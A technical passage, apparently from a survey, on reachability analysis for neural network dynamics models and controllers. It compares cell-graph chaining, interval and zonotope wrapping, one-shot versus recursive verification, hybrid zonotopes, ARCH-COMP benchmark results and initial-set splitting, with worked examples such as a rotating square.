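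He also shows that if we repeatedly subdivide closed cells and choose a path on each grid that refines the previous one, exactly one trajectory runs through all the chosen cells. By compactness, any particular spurious path disappears after finitely many subdivisions, meaning that no path on the finer grid stays inside the original path's cells. A new spurious path may still reach the same unsafe region by a longer route.

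### A finer grid over an unbounded horizon

Under the identity map f(x) = x, no state ever moves, but a finite abstraction can still contain a path across the whole state space. Divide [0, 1] into n closed cells of width 1/n. Each cell maps to itself and shares an endpoint with each neighbour, so it has arrows to itself and its neighbours. A path can therefore go from the first cell to the last in n − 1 steps. With 100 times as many cells, the path takes about 100 times as many steps but still reaches the last cell. Each jump is exactly one cell width, and the pseudo-orbit strays by the full N(δ + ε) that the bound allows for L = 1.

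Every cell is also reachable from every other, at any resolution, when any connected region is divided into finitely many closed cells. Suppose some cells were unreachable from a cell q. The reachable cells and the unreachable ones would then form two closed sets that together cover the region. Because the region is connected, these sets would share a point, so some reachable cell would touch an unreachable one. But touching cells have arrows between them, so the unreachable cell would be reachable, which is a contradiction.

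Half-open cells with exact transitions would avoid the problem because each cell would have only a self-loop, but any outward rounding restores the other arrows. *An Algorithmic Approach to Chain Recurrence* (Kalies, Mischaikow and VanderVorst, 2005) widens images by a bound on the numerical error, and its theory requires the image of each cell to lie in the interior of the union of its successors. A network trained with a short time step is close to the identity, and a version of this problem occurs with the slowly braking car in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

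As the grid becomes finer, the union of the cells that a search reaches shrinks towards the chain-reachable set. A state is chain-reachable from an initial set if, for every positive jump size, some pseudo-orbit leads from the initial set to that state with all its jumps below that size. For the identity map on a connected region, the chain-reachable set is the whole region, while the truly reachable set is just the initial set.

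In the limit, refinement leaves exactly the chain-reachable states. Let S be the union of all cells reached from the initial cells, where the state space is bounded, the cells are closed and f is continuous. All successors of a cell in S are also in S, so under the condition that Kalies and colleagues impose, f maps S into its own interior. The image of S is therefore at least some distance m > 0 from every point outside S. A pseudo-orbit that starts in S with jumps smaller than m can never leave, so S contains every chain-reachable state. Conversely, each state in S is the end of a pseudo-orbit with jumps of at most δ + ε, so only chain-reachable states remain as δ and ε go to zero.

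If the chain-reachable set is a positive distance from the forbidden set, some finite resolution is enough to prove safety for all time. If the two sets intersect, no amount of refinement will produce a proof, even when every real trajectory is safe.

*Continuity and computability of reachable sets* (Collins, 2004) shows that the obstacle extends beyond grids. An algorithm that uses only approximations of f can compute arbitrarily accurate outer bounds on the reachable set only if the closure of that set equals the chain-reachable set. A finite computation uses f to finite accuracy, so its answer must also be correct for slightly perturbed systems. Collins adds that an exact description of f may allow more to be computed. A network's stored weights describe f exactly, so the theorem does not rule out a method that analyses the weights directly. A cell graph, however, retains only outer bounds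 on f.

His example is

f(x) = c + x + x² − 9x⁴.

With c = 0, the states −1/3, 0 and 1/3 are fixed points. A trajectory from −0.1 climbs towards 0 but never reaches it. For any small positive c, the fixed point at 0 disappears, and the trajectory passes 0 and continues to the neighbourhood of 1/3. At c = 0, the states between 0 and 1/3 are therefore chain-reachable from −0.1 but not reachable. If states above 0.2 are forbidden, the system is safe, yet a graph that satisfies the interior condition has a path to an unsafe cell at every resolution. For a network trained to imitate a physical system, this path deserves some attention, because a model error too small for the engineer to measure could determine whether the real system crosses 0.

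The reachable and chain-reachable sets often differ for at least one starting state. *A Necessary Condition on Chain Reachable Robustness of Dynamical Systems* (2020) claims that, on a connected, compact space, they can agree for every starting state only if f has no unstable fixed point or cycle. The tent map has an unstable fixed point at 0. A trajectory that starts there never moves, but a tiny jump leads away, and the chain-reachable set is all of [0, 1]. If the initial set is a whole cell [0, h], the two sets agree, because repeated doubling spreads real trajectories from that cell over all of [0, 1]. Unstable points therefore cause less disagreement for sets of starting states than for single states.

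Cycles in the graph, which block proofs that a system eventually reaches a given region, have a similar limit. Osipenko proves that as the grid becomes finer, the region covered by cells on cycles shrinks towards the chain recurrent set, the states that can return to themselves with arbitrarily small jumps. Kalies and colleagues use this convergence to give a new definition of that set. Subdividing cells with self-loops, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for the mountain car, can therefore remove every cycle from a closed region that contains no chain recurrent state.

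Osipenko tested this on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has one resting point and one periodic orbit. He started with 49 unit squares and in each round divided each cell that lay on a cycle into four. The first subdivision separated the resting point from the orbit, and by the sixth round only small neighbourhoods of the two remained. The convergence theorem gives no rate, but Hruska's *Rigorous numerical models for the dynamics of complex Hénon mappings* derives explicit estimates for box graphs of certain polynomial maps.

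### When a spurious path is a near miss

The error bound limits the distance between a path and the trajectory with the same start, but a trajectory with a different start may match the path much more closely. A trajectory shadows a pseudo-orbit within distance s if it is within s of the pseudo-orbit at every step. If such a trajectory exists for a small s, the spurious path is close to a real trajectory, even though none follows it exactly.

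Expansion, which makes the earlier bound explode, can make shadowing easy. Take f(x) = 1.2x on the real line and a pseudo-orbit x_0, …, x_N with jumps of at most J. Instead of matching the start, match the end by setting y_N = x_N, and trace the real trajectory backwards. Going back one step divides distances by 1.2, so

|y_i − x_i| = |y_{i+1} − f(x_i)|/1.2 ≤ (|y_{i+1} − x_{i+1}| + J)/1.2.

These errors add up to less than J/(1.2 − 1) = 5J at every step, however long the path, which is the same limit as for L = 0.8. The trajectory that starts at the same point as the path may be 45,497J away from it after 50 steps, but another trajectory stays within 5J of the path throughout.

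A map that contracts some directions and expands others requires both methods at once. For the map that sends (u, v) to (0.8u, 1.2v), the trajectory that matches the pseudo-orbit's first u and last v stays within 5J of it in each coordinate. The shadowing lemma, due to Anosov and Bowen, extends this idea to hyperbolic sets of smooth invertible maps, where every direction is uniformly contracting or expanding. For every s > 0, there is a jump size below which every pseudo-orbit in the set stays within s of a real trajectory.

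In the earlier tent map, cut at 0.6 (27/45) into a left cell L and a right cell R, a real trajectory comes within 1/45, or about 0.022, of following the spurious path R → R → L → L. The trajectory visits 26/45, 38/45, 14/45 and 28/45. Its first point is 1/45 to the left of R, its second and third points are in the cells the path requires, and its last point is 1/45 to the right of L.

A shadowed path to an unsafe cell shows that the safety margin is small, but it does not prove a violation, because the shadowing trajectory may start just outside the initial set or pass just outside the forbidden one. Suppose that no trajectory starting within s of an initial cell ever comes within s of a forbidden state, and that every pseudo-orbit with jumps up to δ + ε has a trajectory that shadows it within s. Then the graph has no path of any length to an unsafe cell.

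Shadowing fails for the identity map. A pseudo-orbit can move from 0 to 1 in arbitrarily small jumps, but every real trajectory stays where it starts, and even the closest one, at 1/2, is 1/2 away from the pseudo-orbit at both ends. Shadowing also fails for Collins's map at c = 0, where the slope at the resting state 0 is 1. No trajectory crosses from −0.1 to 0.2, so one that starts within 0.1 of −0.1 can't end within 0.1 of 0.2.

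A trained network may have regions of both kinds. Its ReLUs can make it constant in some directions, it may fold the state space as the tent map does, and it is not differentiable at its kinks, so the classical shadowing lemma usually does not apply directly. Unless the analyst has shown contraction or some form of shadowing, a spurious path over a long horizon could stay close to a real trajectory or end far from all of them.

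## Direct multi-step reachability and the wrapping effect

Direct multi-step reachability starts from the initial set and computes a set that contains every state the network can reach after t steps, without returning to cells in between. For the map x + 0.3, interval arithmetic computes the reachable set exactly, so it produces none of the false endpoints found in the graph of unit cells.

This example is easy because a shifted interval is still an interval. In two or more dimensions, the image of a box is usually not a box, so a program has to enclose it in a shape it can store before taking the next step. The enclosure adds points that no trajectory reaches. The next step moves those points along with the real states, and the next enclosure adds more. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

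### A rotating square

Ramon Moore, who developed interval analysis in the 1960s, used rotation to illustrate the effect. A network with a single linear layer can rotate the square [−1, 1]² by 45 degrees around its centre at each step. After one step the square becomes a diamond with its corners on the axes, √2 from the centre. The smallest box around the diamond is [−√2, √2]², which has an area of 8. The diamond has an area of 4, so half of the box is unreachable.

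If the program stores this box, the second step rotates the whole box, and the new enclosure has a half-width of 2. Each further step multiplies the half-width by √2.

| Steps | Half-width of the smallest box around the true set | Half-width when boxing after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |
| 16 | 1 | 256 |

After 8 steps, the true square has made one full turn, and the computed box has 256 times its area. After 16 steps, the ratio is 65,536. A tighter verifier would not help, because each box is already the smallest one that contains the image of the box before it.

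The same calculation works for any linear map f(x) = Ax. Take a box with radius r_j in coordinate j. Coordinate i of the image is the sum of the terms A_ij x_j, and inside a box each x_j can vary independently, so the radius of the image in coordinate i is the sum of |A_ij| r_j. Write |A| for the matrix of absolute values of the entries of A. Then

r(t+1) = |A| r(t), and therefore r(t) = |A|^t r(0).

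The smallest box around the true set after t steps has radii |A^t| r(0). This differs from |A|^t r(0) because positive and negative terms can cancel in A^t but not in |A|^t.

In the long run, the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) determines how fast the true set grows or shrinks. The spectral radius of |A|, which is never smaller, determines how fast the boxes grow. For the 45-degree rotation, the spectral radii are 1 and √2, respectively.

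The boxes can grow without limit while the true set shrinks to a point. If each step turns the square by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.8, the spectral radius is 0.8 for A and about 1.13 for |A|. After 20 steps, the true square has a half-width of about 0.012, while the computed box has one of 11.8. If A has no negative entries, then |A| = A, and boxing after every step gives the same final box as boxing once at the end.

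Shortening the time step makes the problem worse here, because the larger number of turns outweighs the smaller excess from each one. A rotation by an angle θ multiplies the half-width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Eight turns of 45 degrees give a factor of 16, but 360 turns of one degree give about 480, and the factor approaches e^{2π}, or about 535, as the steps become smaller.

### Shapes that keep more information

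The classical remedies for wrapping store more about the image than its range in each coordinate. Rudolf Lohner's method, from the 1980s, uses a box in a moving coordinate frame. At each step the program applies A to the frame's axes, then makes them perpendicular again with a QR factorization, which splits a matrix into a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and a triangular matrix. The frame turns with the rotating square, so the half-width stays at 1. The method preserves the set's orientation but not its skew, so if a step shears a square into a parallelogram, the program has to enclose it in a rectangle.

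Zonotopes preserve linear relationships between coordinates. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + ξ_1 g_1 + … + ξ_m g_m, with each ξ_i between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g_i are the generators. A linear map sends it to another zonotope with centre Ac and generators Ag_i, so there is no wrapping in a linear step.

A ReLU introduces some error, but the zonotope still preserves much of the relationship between the ReLU's input and output. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and y = max(x, 0). A zonotope can enclose y between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2 by adding one generator. If the next layer computes x − y, the true result lies between −1 and 0. The zonotope gives −1 to 0.5, while interval analysis, which keeps only the separate ranges of x and y, gives −2 to 1. Because each such approximation adds a generator, a program may merge generators to save memory, which brings back some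 of the wrapping.

Taylor models also preserve curved relationships. A Taylor model represents the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that bounds the error. For example, if the second coordinate is the square of the first, a polynomial of degree two represents the curve exactly, while a zonotope has to cover it with a region of positive area. The polynomial also records which initial state each later state came from. Wrapping can still enlarge the error interval, though, and a ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink.

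Analyzing a system with a neural controller often requires two of these representations, such as a Taylor model for the equations of motion and a zonotope for the network. The program must convert between them in every control cycle, and the conversion can lose the connection between each state and its command. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller returns u = −x/2. Each step halves the state, so ten steps shrink [−1, 1] to about ±0.001. If the conversion keeps only the separate ranges of x and u, the analysis must allow every pairing of the two, and the computed range grows to [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and about ±58 after ten.

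Cai and colleagues dealt with the same loss in the taxiing aircraft. A neural dynamics model without a separate controller needs no such conversion, because a single network produces the whole next state. An analysis that proceeds one step at a time still needs an enclosure after each step.

### Recursive and one-shot analysis

A network verifier can also bound several steps at once. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, compare this with the step-by-step approach. Write P(X; g) for the set that a verifier returns when it bounds the outputs of a network g on an input set X. With X_0 as the initial set, recursive analysis computes

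R_0 = X_0, R_{t+1} = P(R_t; f),

so each bound is the input for the next. One-shot analysis computes

R_t = P(X_0; f^t),

where f^t is f composed with itself t times. In practice this means stacking t copies of the network and treating them as one deeper network. If there are disturbances, each copy receives its own.

For the rotating square, one-shot analysis gives the middle column of the table because the verifier only has to box the final set. One-shot analysis seems likely to be slower, but Chen and colleagues prove that it is never looser for a large class of verifiers. They also give an example outside that class in which it is looser.

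The class consists of what they call separable verifiers. Such a verifier describes each operation in the network by constraints on its inputs and outputs. For a ReLU y = max(x, 0) whose input ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, one common choice is the triangle

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The verifier then minimises several linear functions c_i · x of the final state subject to all the constraints. Each minimum gives one face of a polytope that contains the reachable set, and the polytope is a box if the directions c_i lie along the axes. The constraints are separable if those for different operations share no auxiliary variables. Exact verifiers for ReLU networks belong to the separable class because they are equivalent to an encoding that gives each ReLU its own binary variable. Backward linear bound propagation also belongs to this class. It starts at the output and substitutes linear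 bounds layer by layer back to the input.

The two-step case shows the idea of the proof. One-shot analysis minimises c · x_2 over all triples x_0, x_1, x_2 that satisfy the constraints of both copies of the network, where x_1 is both the output of the first copy and the input of the second. Recursive analysis first computes a polytope containing the possible values of x_1, then lets x_1 be any point in that polytope. Every triple that one-shot analysis allows has its x_1 in the polytope, so recursive analysis allows it too. Recursive analysis therefore minimises over a set that is at least as large, so its bound is either the same or looser. Repeating the argument for each intermediate state covers any number of steps.

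The extra candidates have the same defect as a spurious path. A point x_1 belongs to the polytope if, for each face, some starting state leads to a point at least as far out as x_1 in that face's direction. The starting state can differ from face to face, so there may be no single starting state that leads to x_1.

The proof assumes that both analyses use the same constraints for each operation. Some verifiers replace the lower sides of the triangle with a single line y ≥ αx and choose the slope α based on the neuron's computed range. The two analyses may then use different slopes, a case the proof does not cover.

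For their counterexample, Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate the Rayleigh-Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables. One-shot analysis gave the tighter boxes with backward linear bounds, as the theorem requires, but gave the looser ones within two steps with forward linear bounds. Forward propagation works from the first layer to the last, bounding each neuron above and below by linear functions of the network's input. Chen and colleagues could not find a separable optimisation problem that corresponds to this method.

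Wrapping inside the network is a plausible cause. When forward propagation passes through a layer with weight matrix W, the gap between the upper and lower functions is multiplied by |W|, just as box radii are multiplied by |A|, so positive and negative weights don't cancel. Stacking several networks gives the gap more layers to grow through. Recursive analysis encloses the state in a box after each step and starts again with no gap. This adds wrapping between steps but keeps the gap from carrying over to the next step, and either effect can be larger.

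### What the longer query costs

Chen and colleagues then tested both approaches on a cart that balances a pole. A network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs learned to predict the system's next state under an existing controller, so it was a neural dynamics model in the strict sense. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular speed. Each step represents 0.05 seconds. The initial set spanned 0.2 metres in position, 0.2 metres per second in velocity, 0.07 radians in angle and 0.2 radians per second in angular speed.

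With a linear-programming verifier based on the triangle constraints, the recursive boxes quickly became too conservative over 8 steps, while the one-shot boxes were still informative after 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion. For the first 8 steps, the recursive method took 3.1 seconds of solver time and the one-shot method took 161.3 seconds, about 52 times as long. The one-shot query for step 8 covers a network with 1,600 hidden neurons, and the query for step 30 covers one with 6,000.

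In a second cart-pole experiment, Chen and colleagues used a model with a linear part, a small network for the remaining dynamics, a neural controller and a disturbance. They analyzed it with backward linear bounds, which are faster than the linear-programming verifier but looser. One-shot analysis was again tighter than step-by-step analysis and took 2.22 seconds rather than 1.01, but both became too conservative after three steps. One-shot analysis avoids the error from intermediate boxes, but it still has to approximate each ReLU or other activation function, and the error from those approximations also accumulates as the stacked network gets deeper.

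Recursive analysis also improves if the verifier bounds each reachable set in more directions. On the oscillator, Chen and colleagues replaced boxes, which have four faces in two dimensions, with eight-faced polygons, and the gap between recursive and direct analysis narrowed. For the rotating square, an octagon with faces along the axes and the diagonals can represent both the square and the diamond exactly, so a 45-degree rotation causes no wrapping. In higher dimensions it is harder to find a small set of directions that works well, and each direction requires another optimisation.

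Chen and colleagues credit OVERT, a verification method for nonlinear systems with neural controllers, with showing earlier that one-shot analysis reduces compounding error. OVERT encloses the nonlinear equations of motion between piecewise linear bounds. A ReLU controller is already piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver, which handles both yes-or-no and continuous variables, can then treat the equations and the network as a single problem over several steps. The OVERT paper calls this the symbolic approach because intermediate states remain variables instead of becoming fixed boxes.

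An analyst can also combine the two methods by running one-shot queries over a few steps at a time and boxing the state only between them. Chen and colleagues recommend composing as many steps as time and memory allow. In the rotating-square example, the timing of the boxes matters as well as their number. Over 24 steps, boxing after every step gives a half-width of 4,096, and boxing after every third step gives 16. Boxing after every second step uses more boxes than boxing after every third but gives a half-width of 1, because two steps turn the square by 90 degrees and its image is then exactly a box. Temporal refinement automates this choice with an algorithm that decides when to run a slow query over many steps and when a fast one is good enough. For a network, the best times are usually not obvious in advance, so finding them takes extra computation.

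### Exact reachable sets

Boxes, zonotopes and the polytopes in Chen and colleagues' proof are all convex, so they contain the straight line between any two of their points. A ReLU network can bend a straight segment into a V, and any convex enclosure of the V must also include the region between its arms. Zhang and Xu avoid this error in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* by using hybrid zonotopes, which can be nonconvex. A hybrid zonotope has the same form as a zonotope, but some of its coefficients must be −1 or 1, and linear equations can link the coefficients. Each choice of binary coefficients gives one convex piece, so a hybrid zonotope with n binary coefficients can represent a union of up to 2^n pieces.

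Their algorithm goes through the network one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input is positive for some states in the set and negative for others, the algorithm cuts the set in two where the input is zero. The ReLU outputs zero on the negative part, so the algorithm flattens that part, leaves the positive part unchanged, and takes the union of the two. The result is the network's exact output set.

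Zhang and Xu apply this to linear systems with a ReLU controller, where it gives the exact reachable set at every step. A mixed-integer program then checks whether that set intersects the unsafe set. The sets intersect if and only if some trajectory is in the unsafe set at that step, so there are no false alarms. If the neural dynamics model f is a ReLU network, the same algorithm can compute f(R_t) exactly from R_t.

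The drawback is the size of the representation. Each union turns n binary coefficients into 2n + 1, with n from each part and one more to choose between them. Starting from an ordinary zonotope, m neurons that all need a cut produce 2^m − 1 binary coefficients. A network of ten such neurons produces 1,023 after one step and 1,048,575 after two. The number of continuous coefficients grows even faster, roughly as 4^m in the worst case.

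An exact encoding can use fewer variables. The standard mixed-integer encoding, which Chen and colleagues include among the separable ones, uses one binary variable per ReLU, so ten neurons over two steps need 20. The hybrid zonotope grows faster because each union copies the description of everything that came before. Even with the compact encoding, the solver may have to try a number of combinations exponential in the number of binary variables.

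To limit the growth, Zhang and Xu allow some binary coefficients to take any value between −1 and 1. They prove that doing this for all the binary coefficients of a set produced by their method gives the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull fills in the gaps between the set's pieces, so if some trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it can cover the obstacle and cause a false alarm. Taking the hull after every step also brings back wrapping, because each step then moves the filled-in states as well.

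### Results from the ARCH competitions

ARCH, a yearly workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, runs a friendly competition for tools that analyse neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four of those tools on the same benchmarks and hardware. All the benchmarks combine known equations of motion with a neural controller, so they provide only indirect evidence about learned dynamics models. The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

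The outcomes hardly changed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report one more verified instance than in 2024, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 outcomes as essentially the same as those of 2025. The most notable progress in 2026 was in speed. The time taken by JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models for the equations and zonotopes for the network, fell from 40 minutes to 14 on a double pendulum after its developers rewrote part of the software.

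The table shows how three of the tools did in 2026 on some of the harder problems. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models. "Pieces" are the parts of the initial set that a tool analysed separately.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | only from a smaller initial set |
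| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not verified | verified, 67 s, 225 pieces | verified, 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Robot navigation, standard training | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s, 640 pieces | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s, 25 pieces | verified, 7.6 s |
| Cart-pole | only from a smaller initial set | not verified | not verified |
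| Spacecraft docking | not verified | not verified | only from a smaller initial set |

No single representation is best on every benchmark. On the quadrotor, CORA handled the full initial set, in which six variables each range over ±0.4. JuliaReach succeeded only when those ranges were reduced to ±0.004, giving an initial set with a trillionth of the volume. On the double pendulum, CORA failed, while the other two tools succeeded by dividing the initial set. Smaller pieces reduce the approximation error within each step, and tracking each piece separately avoids merging them into one large enclosure.

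The navigation benchmark shows that the network itself affects how hard verification is. Both versions have the same robot, obstacle and goal, and their controllers are the same size, but the second controller was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard controller, which it could verify only by repeatedly splitting the set.

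In the cart-pole benchmark, error seems to accumulate over many steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the analysis covers 10 seconds, so the tool must pass through the network 500 times. CORA verified the benchmark only after each range of the initial set was reduced to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves about 2.6 percent of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high frequency of control steps may increase conservatism. That would be consistent with the rotating square, where 360 small turns produce far more wrapping than eight large ones.

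The reason for the failures on the docking benchmark is less clear. In this benchmark, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement, which no other benchmark has. However, they also report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" although simulations look stable, and CORA does not use the requirement to compute that set. JuliaReach proved the same requirement when the range of initial velocities was narrowed from ±0.28 to ±0.14. The spacecraft's equations of motion are linear, so much of the growth probably comes from repeatedly bounding the controller and combining its commands with the state.

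## Comparing chained cells with direct reachability

Recursive boxing and cell chaining both enlarge the computed set after every step. Recursive boxing puts a single box around the whole image, so it adds more excess when the set is larger. Cell chaining rounds the image up to whole cells. If the transitions are exact, every point it adds lies within one cell diameter of the image, however large the set has become. But it rounds at every step, even when a box would fit the image exactly.

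For the map x + 0.3, interval propagation is exact, so chaining cells cannot improve on it. After ten steps, the chained unit cells extend three units below the true reachable set and seven units above it. For the rotating square, chaining is more accurate than interval propagation.

### The rotating square in small pieces

If the square [−1, 1]² rotates by 45 degrees per step, a single box propagated around it has a half-width of 16 after 8 steps and 256 after 16. Suppose an analyst instead cuts the square into 400 sub-boxes of side 0.1 and propagates each one separately, without merging them. Each sub-box starts with a half-width of 0.05, which grows by a factor of √2 per step, to 0.8 after 8 steps and 12.8 after 16. The centres of the sub-boxes follow real trajectories, so they are back where they started after 8 steps and again after 16, with the outermost at 0.95. The union therefore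 has a half-width of 0.95 + 0.8 = 1.75 after 8 steps and 0.95 + 12.8 = 13.75 after 16.

Now suppose the analyst chains cells of side 0.1 with exact transitions. Rotation preserves straight-line distance, so L = 1, and a cell's diameter is 0.1√2 ≈ 0.141. By the pseudo-orbit bound, every point in the chained set after N steps lies within 0.141N of a real trajectory. Real trajectories return to the original square after 8 and 16 steps, so no coordinate in the chained set can exceed 1 + 1.13 = 2.13 after 8 steps or 1 + 2.26 = 3.26 after 16.

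| Method | Half-width after 8 steps | Half-width after 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True set | 1 | 1 |
| One box | 16 | 256 |
| 400 separate sub-boxes | 1.75 | 13.75 |
| Chained cells | at most 2.13 | at most 3.26 |

The figures for chained cells are upper bounds, and a closer calculation lowers them to 1.7 after 8 steps and 2.4 after 16. The calculation tracks the largest coordinate and the largest sum of the two coordinates' absolute values, rounding both outwards to whole cells at each step. Separate sub-boxes give a smaller half-width than chained cells after two steps (1.05 against 1.2), but a much larger one by 16 steps.

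Chaining gives tighter bounds in the long run because rounding also breaks the set back into small pieces. A sub-box that has grown to half-width 0.8 gets a much larger enclosure at the next step than it did at the start. A cell always has side 0.1, so its image never needs a large enclosure. Using a box around each cell's image instead of exact transitions adds at most 0.05 per step, which raises the limits from the pseudo-orbit bound to only 2.53 and 4.06.

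Cutting each side of the square into 20 therefore delays the growth but doesn't change its rate. Since √2 to the power of 8.6 is about 20, each sub-box takes between eight and nine steps to grow as large as the original square. Doubling that delay would require cutting each side into 400, which makes 160,000 sub-boxes. With chained cells, an analyst can double the number of steps and keep the same limit by halving the cells' sides, which takes four times as many cells.

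*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) defines in general how the excess depends on the initial set. The excess is the width of the computed box minus the greatest distance between two real trajectories. The paper uses the largest exponent α for which this excess is at most M(t)·w^α, where w is the initial width and M(t) depends only on time. Even the tightest possible interval bounds can give α = 1, so halving the initial box may only halve the excess. For discrete-time maps that preserve order in every coordinate, such as x + 0.3, the bounds can be exact.

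### When the dynamics contract

Contraction can favour either method. If each step rotates the square by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.6, a box around it shrinks by a factor of about 0.85 per step. After 20 steps, its half-width is 0.037, so the box is narrower than a cell of side 0.1. Chaining can't give a bound that small, because a set of cells is always at least one cell wide.

With a scaling of 0.8, boxes grow even though the true square shrinks. After 40 steps, a single box has a half-width of about 139, and 400 separate sub-boxes extend to about 7 from the origin. The chained cells stay within 0.71 of the origin in each coordinate, by the pseudo-orbit bound for L = 0.8.

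*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) proves a related result for boxes in continuous time. It bounds the distance from a box's corners to a real trajectory in terms of the box's initial width, the verifier's error and the disturbances. At time t, the initial width's contribution is at most e^{ct} times its starting value, where c measures how fast the computed box expands or contracts. If c is negative, this contribution shrinks toward zero, whereas chaining adds a rounding error at every step.

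### Splitting the initial set in practice

In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) tested separate sub-boxes on a double integrator, a point with a position and a velocity that a controller pushes back and forth. The controller was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons, and the analysis covered five steps. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled trajectories, minus one, so an error of 34 means the computed set has 35 times the area of the sampled box.

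They compared two direct methods. Their own, Reach-LP, bounds the controller with linear functions. The earlier Reach-SDP uses semidefinite programming, which is slower but gives tighter bounds.

| Method | Whole initial set | 16 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | error 1,590 in 0.017 s | error 34 in 0.263 s |
| Reach-SDP | error 207 in 42.57 s | error 12 in 670.26 s |

Splitting the set made both methods take about 16 times as long. With splitting, the faster method had about a sixth of the error of Reach-SDP without splitting, and took less than a hundredth of the time. When both methods split the set, Reach-SDP was still tighter, but it took about 2,500 times as long.

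If most of the computed width is excess, and dividing each side into four cuts that excess by a factor of four, the computed area falls by a factor of about 16. Reach-SDP's area fell by almost exactly that much. Reach-LP's fell by a factor of 45, probably because its linear bounds on the controller also fit better over a smaller range of inputs.

Uniform splitting applies the same effort everywhere. Everett and colleagues also describe a version that simulates sample trajectories, finds the subset whose computed reachable set extends farthest beyond those trajectories, and cuts that subset in half. It repeats these steps until it runs out of time or reaches a preset limit.

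Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, split the set again at every step. Their algorithm divides the current box, propagates the pieces, puts one box around their union, and divides that box at the next step. This keeps the number of pieces constant and gives each piece its own bounds on the controller, which reduces one-step error. However, putting a box around the union discards its shape, so the splitting does not reduce the wrapping between steps. On the rotating square, the new box must still reach the corners of the turned square, so its half-width would be 16 after 8 steps and 256 after 16, just as without splitting.

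Harapanahalli and colleagues instead split a box when it is about to become too wide. If its estimated width at the end of the control interval exceeds a limit, their algorithm returns to the start of the interval, cuts every side of the box in half, and follows the pieces separately. The pieces can reuse the network bounds computed for the original box, which saves time because bounding the network is usually the slowest step.

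The test used a vehicle with four state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, over 1.25 seconds. Two rounds of splitting give up to 256 pieces. In the table, "volume" means the volume of the smallest box containing the final computed set.

| Splitting | New network bounds | Time | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | first round only | 1.85 s | 1.988 |
| Adaptive | first round only | 1.58 s | 1.689 |
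| Fixed | both rounds | 4.27 s | 0.803 |
| Adaptive | both rounds | 3.33 s | 0.787 |

Bounding the network again in the second round had a larger effect than choosing where to split. With fixed splitting, it cut the volume by 60 percent at the same depth. Adaptive splitting mainly saved time. With a looser limit on width, the adaptive method took only 2.64 seconds, but the volume rose to 0.986.

Current tools such as CROWN-Reach still split the initial set. The experiments above compare direct methods with one another, not with chained cells, on systems with known equations and neural controllers. Cai and colleagues' taxiing experiment compares chaining with computing two steps together, but its cell counts come from a single starting cell.

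### What each method remembers

A set of cells can approximate any shape to within the size of a cell, so unlike a convex enclosure, it can exclude an obstacle when trajectories pass on both sides of it. Separate sub-boxes can also exclude the obstacle, as long as no sub-box contains trajectories that pass on both sides.

Chaining cells also avoids duplicate work. In direct reachability, if 400 sub-boxes converge on the same small region, the analyst still has to propagate all 400. In a graph of cells, paths that enter the same cell share all later computation, but the cell no longer records where its states came from.

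Direct methods such as Taylor models and one-shot analysis can retain that information. The link between a state and the controller's response within a single step can also matter a great deal. Everett and colleagues tested a baseline that used the same kind of linear bounds as Reach-LP but kept only the range of possible commands. Its error was 654,556, about 400 times that of Reach-LP.

For questions with no time limit, a graph search always ends, but its result may be useless. A region made of upright square cells doesn't line up with the grid after a 45-degree turn. Since rotation preserves area, covering the turned region with whole cells takes at least one more cell at every step. The chained set for the rotating square therefore grows until it leaves any finite grid. When each step also scales the square by 0.8, the rounding errors stay bounded, so a large enough grid contains every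 path and gives a proof that holds for all time.

A direct method can prove safety for all time if a computed set lies inside an earlier one. In recursive analysis, if R_t lies inside R_s for some earlier step s, every later state lies in one of the sets R_s, …, R_{t−1}, so the system is safe forever if all the sets before R_t are safe. A zonotope represents the rotating square exactly and returns to its original shape after two steps, so the proof needs only the square and the diamond. The same argument works in one-shot analysis if R_t lies inside the initial set.

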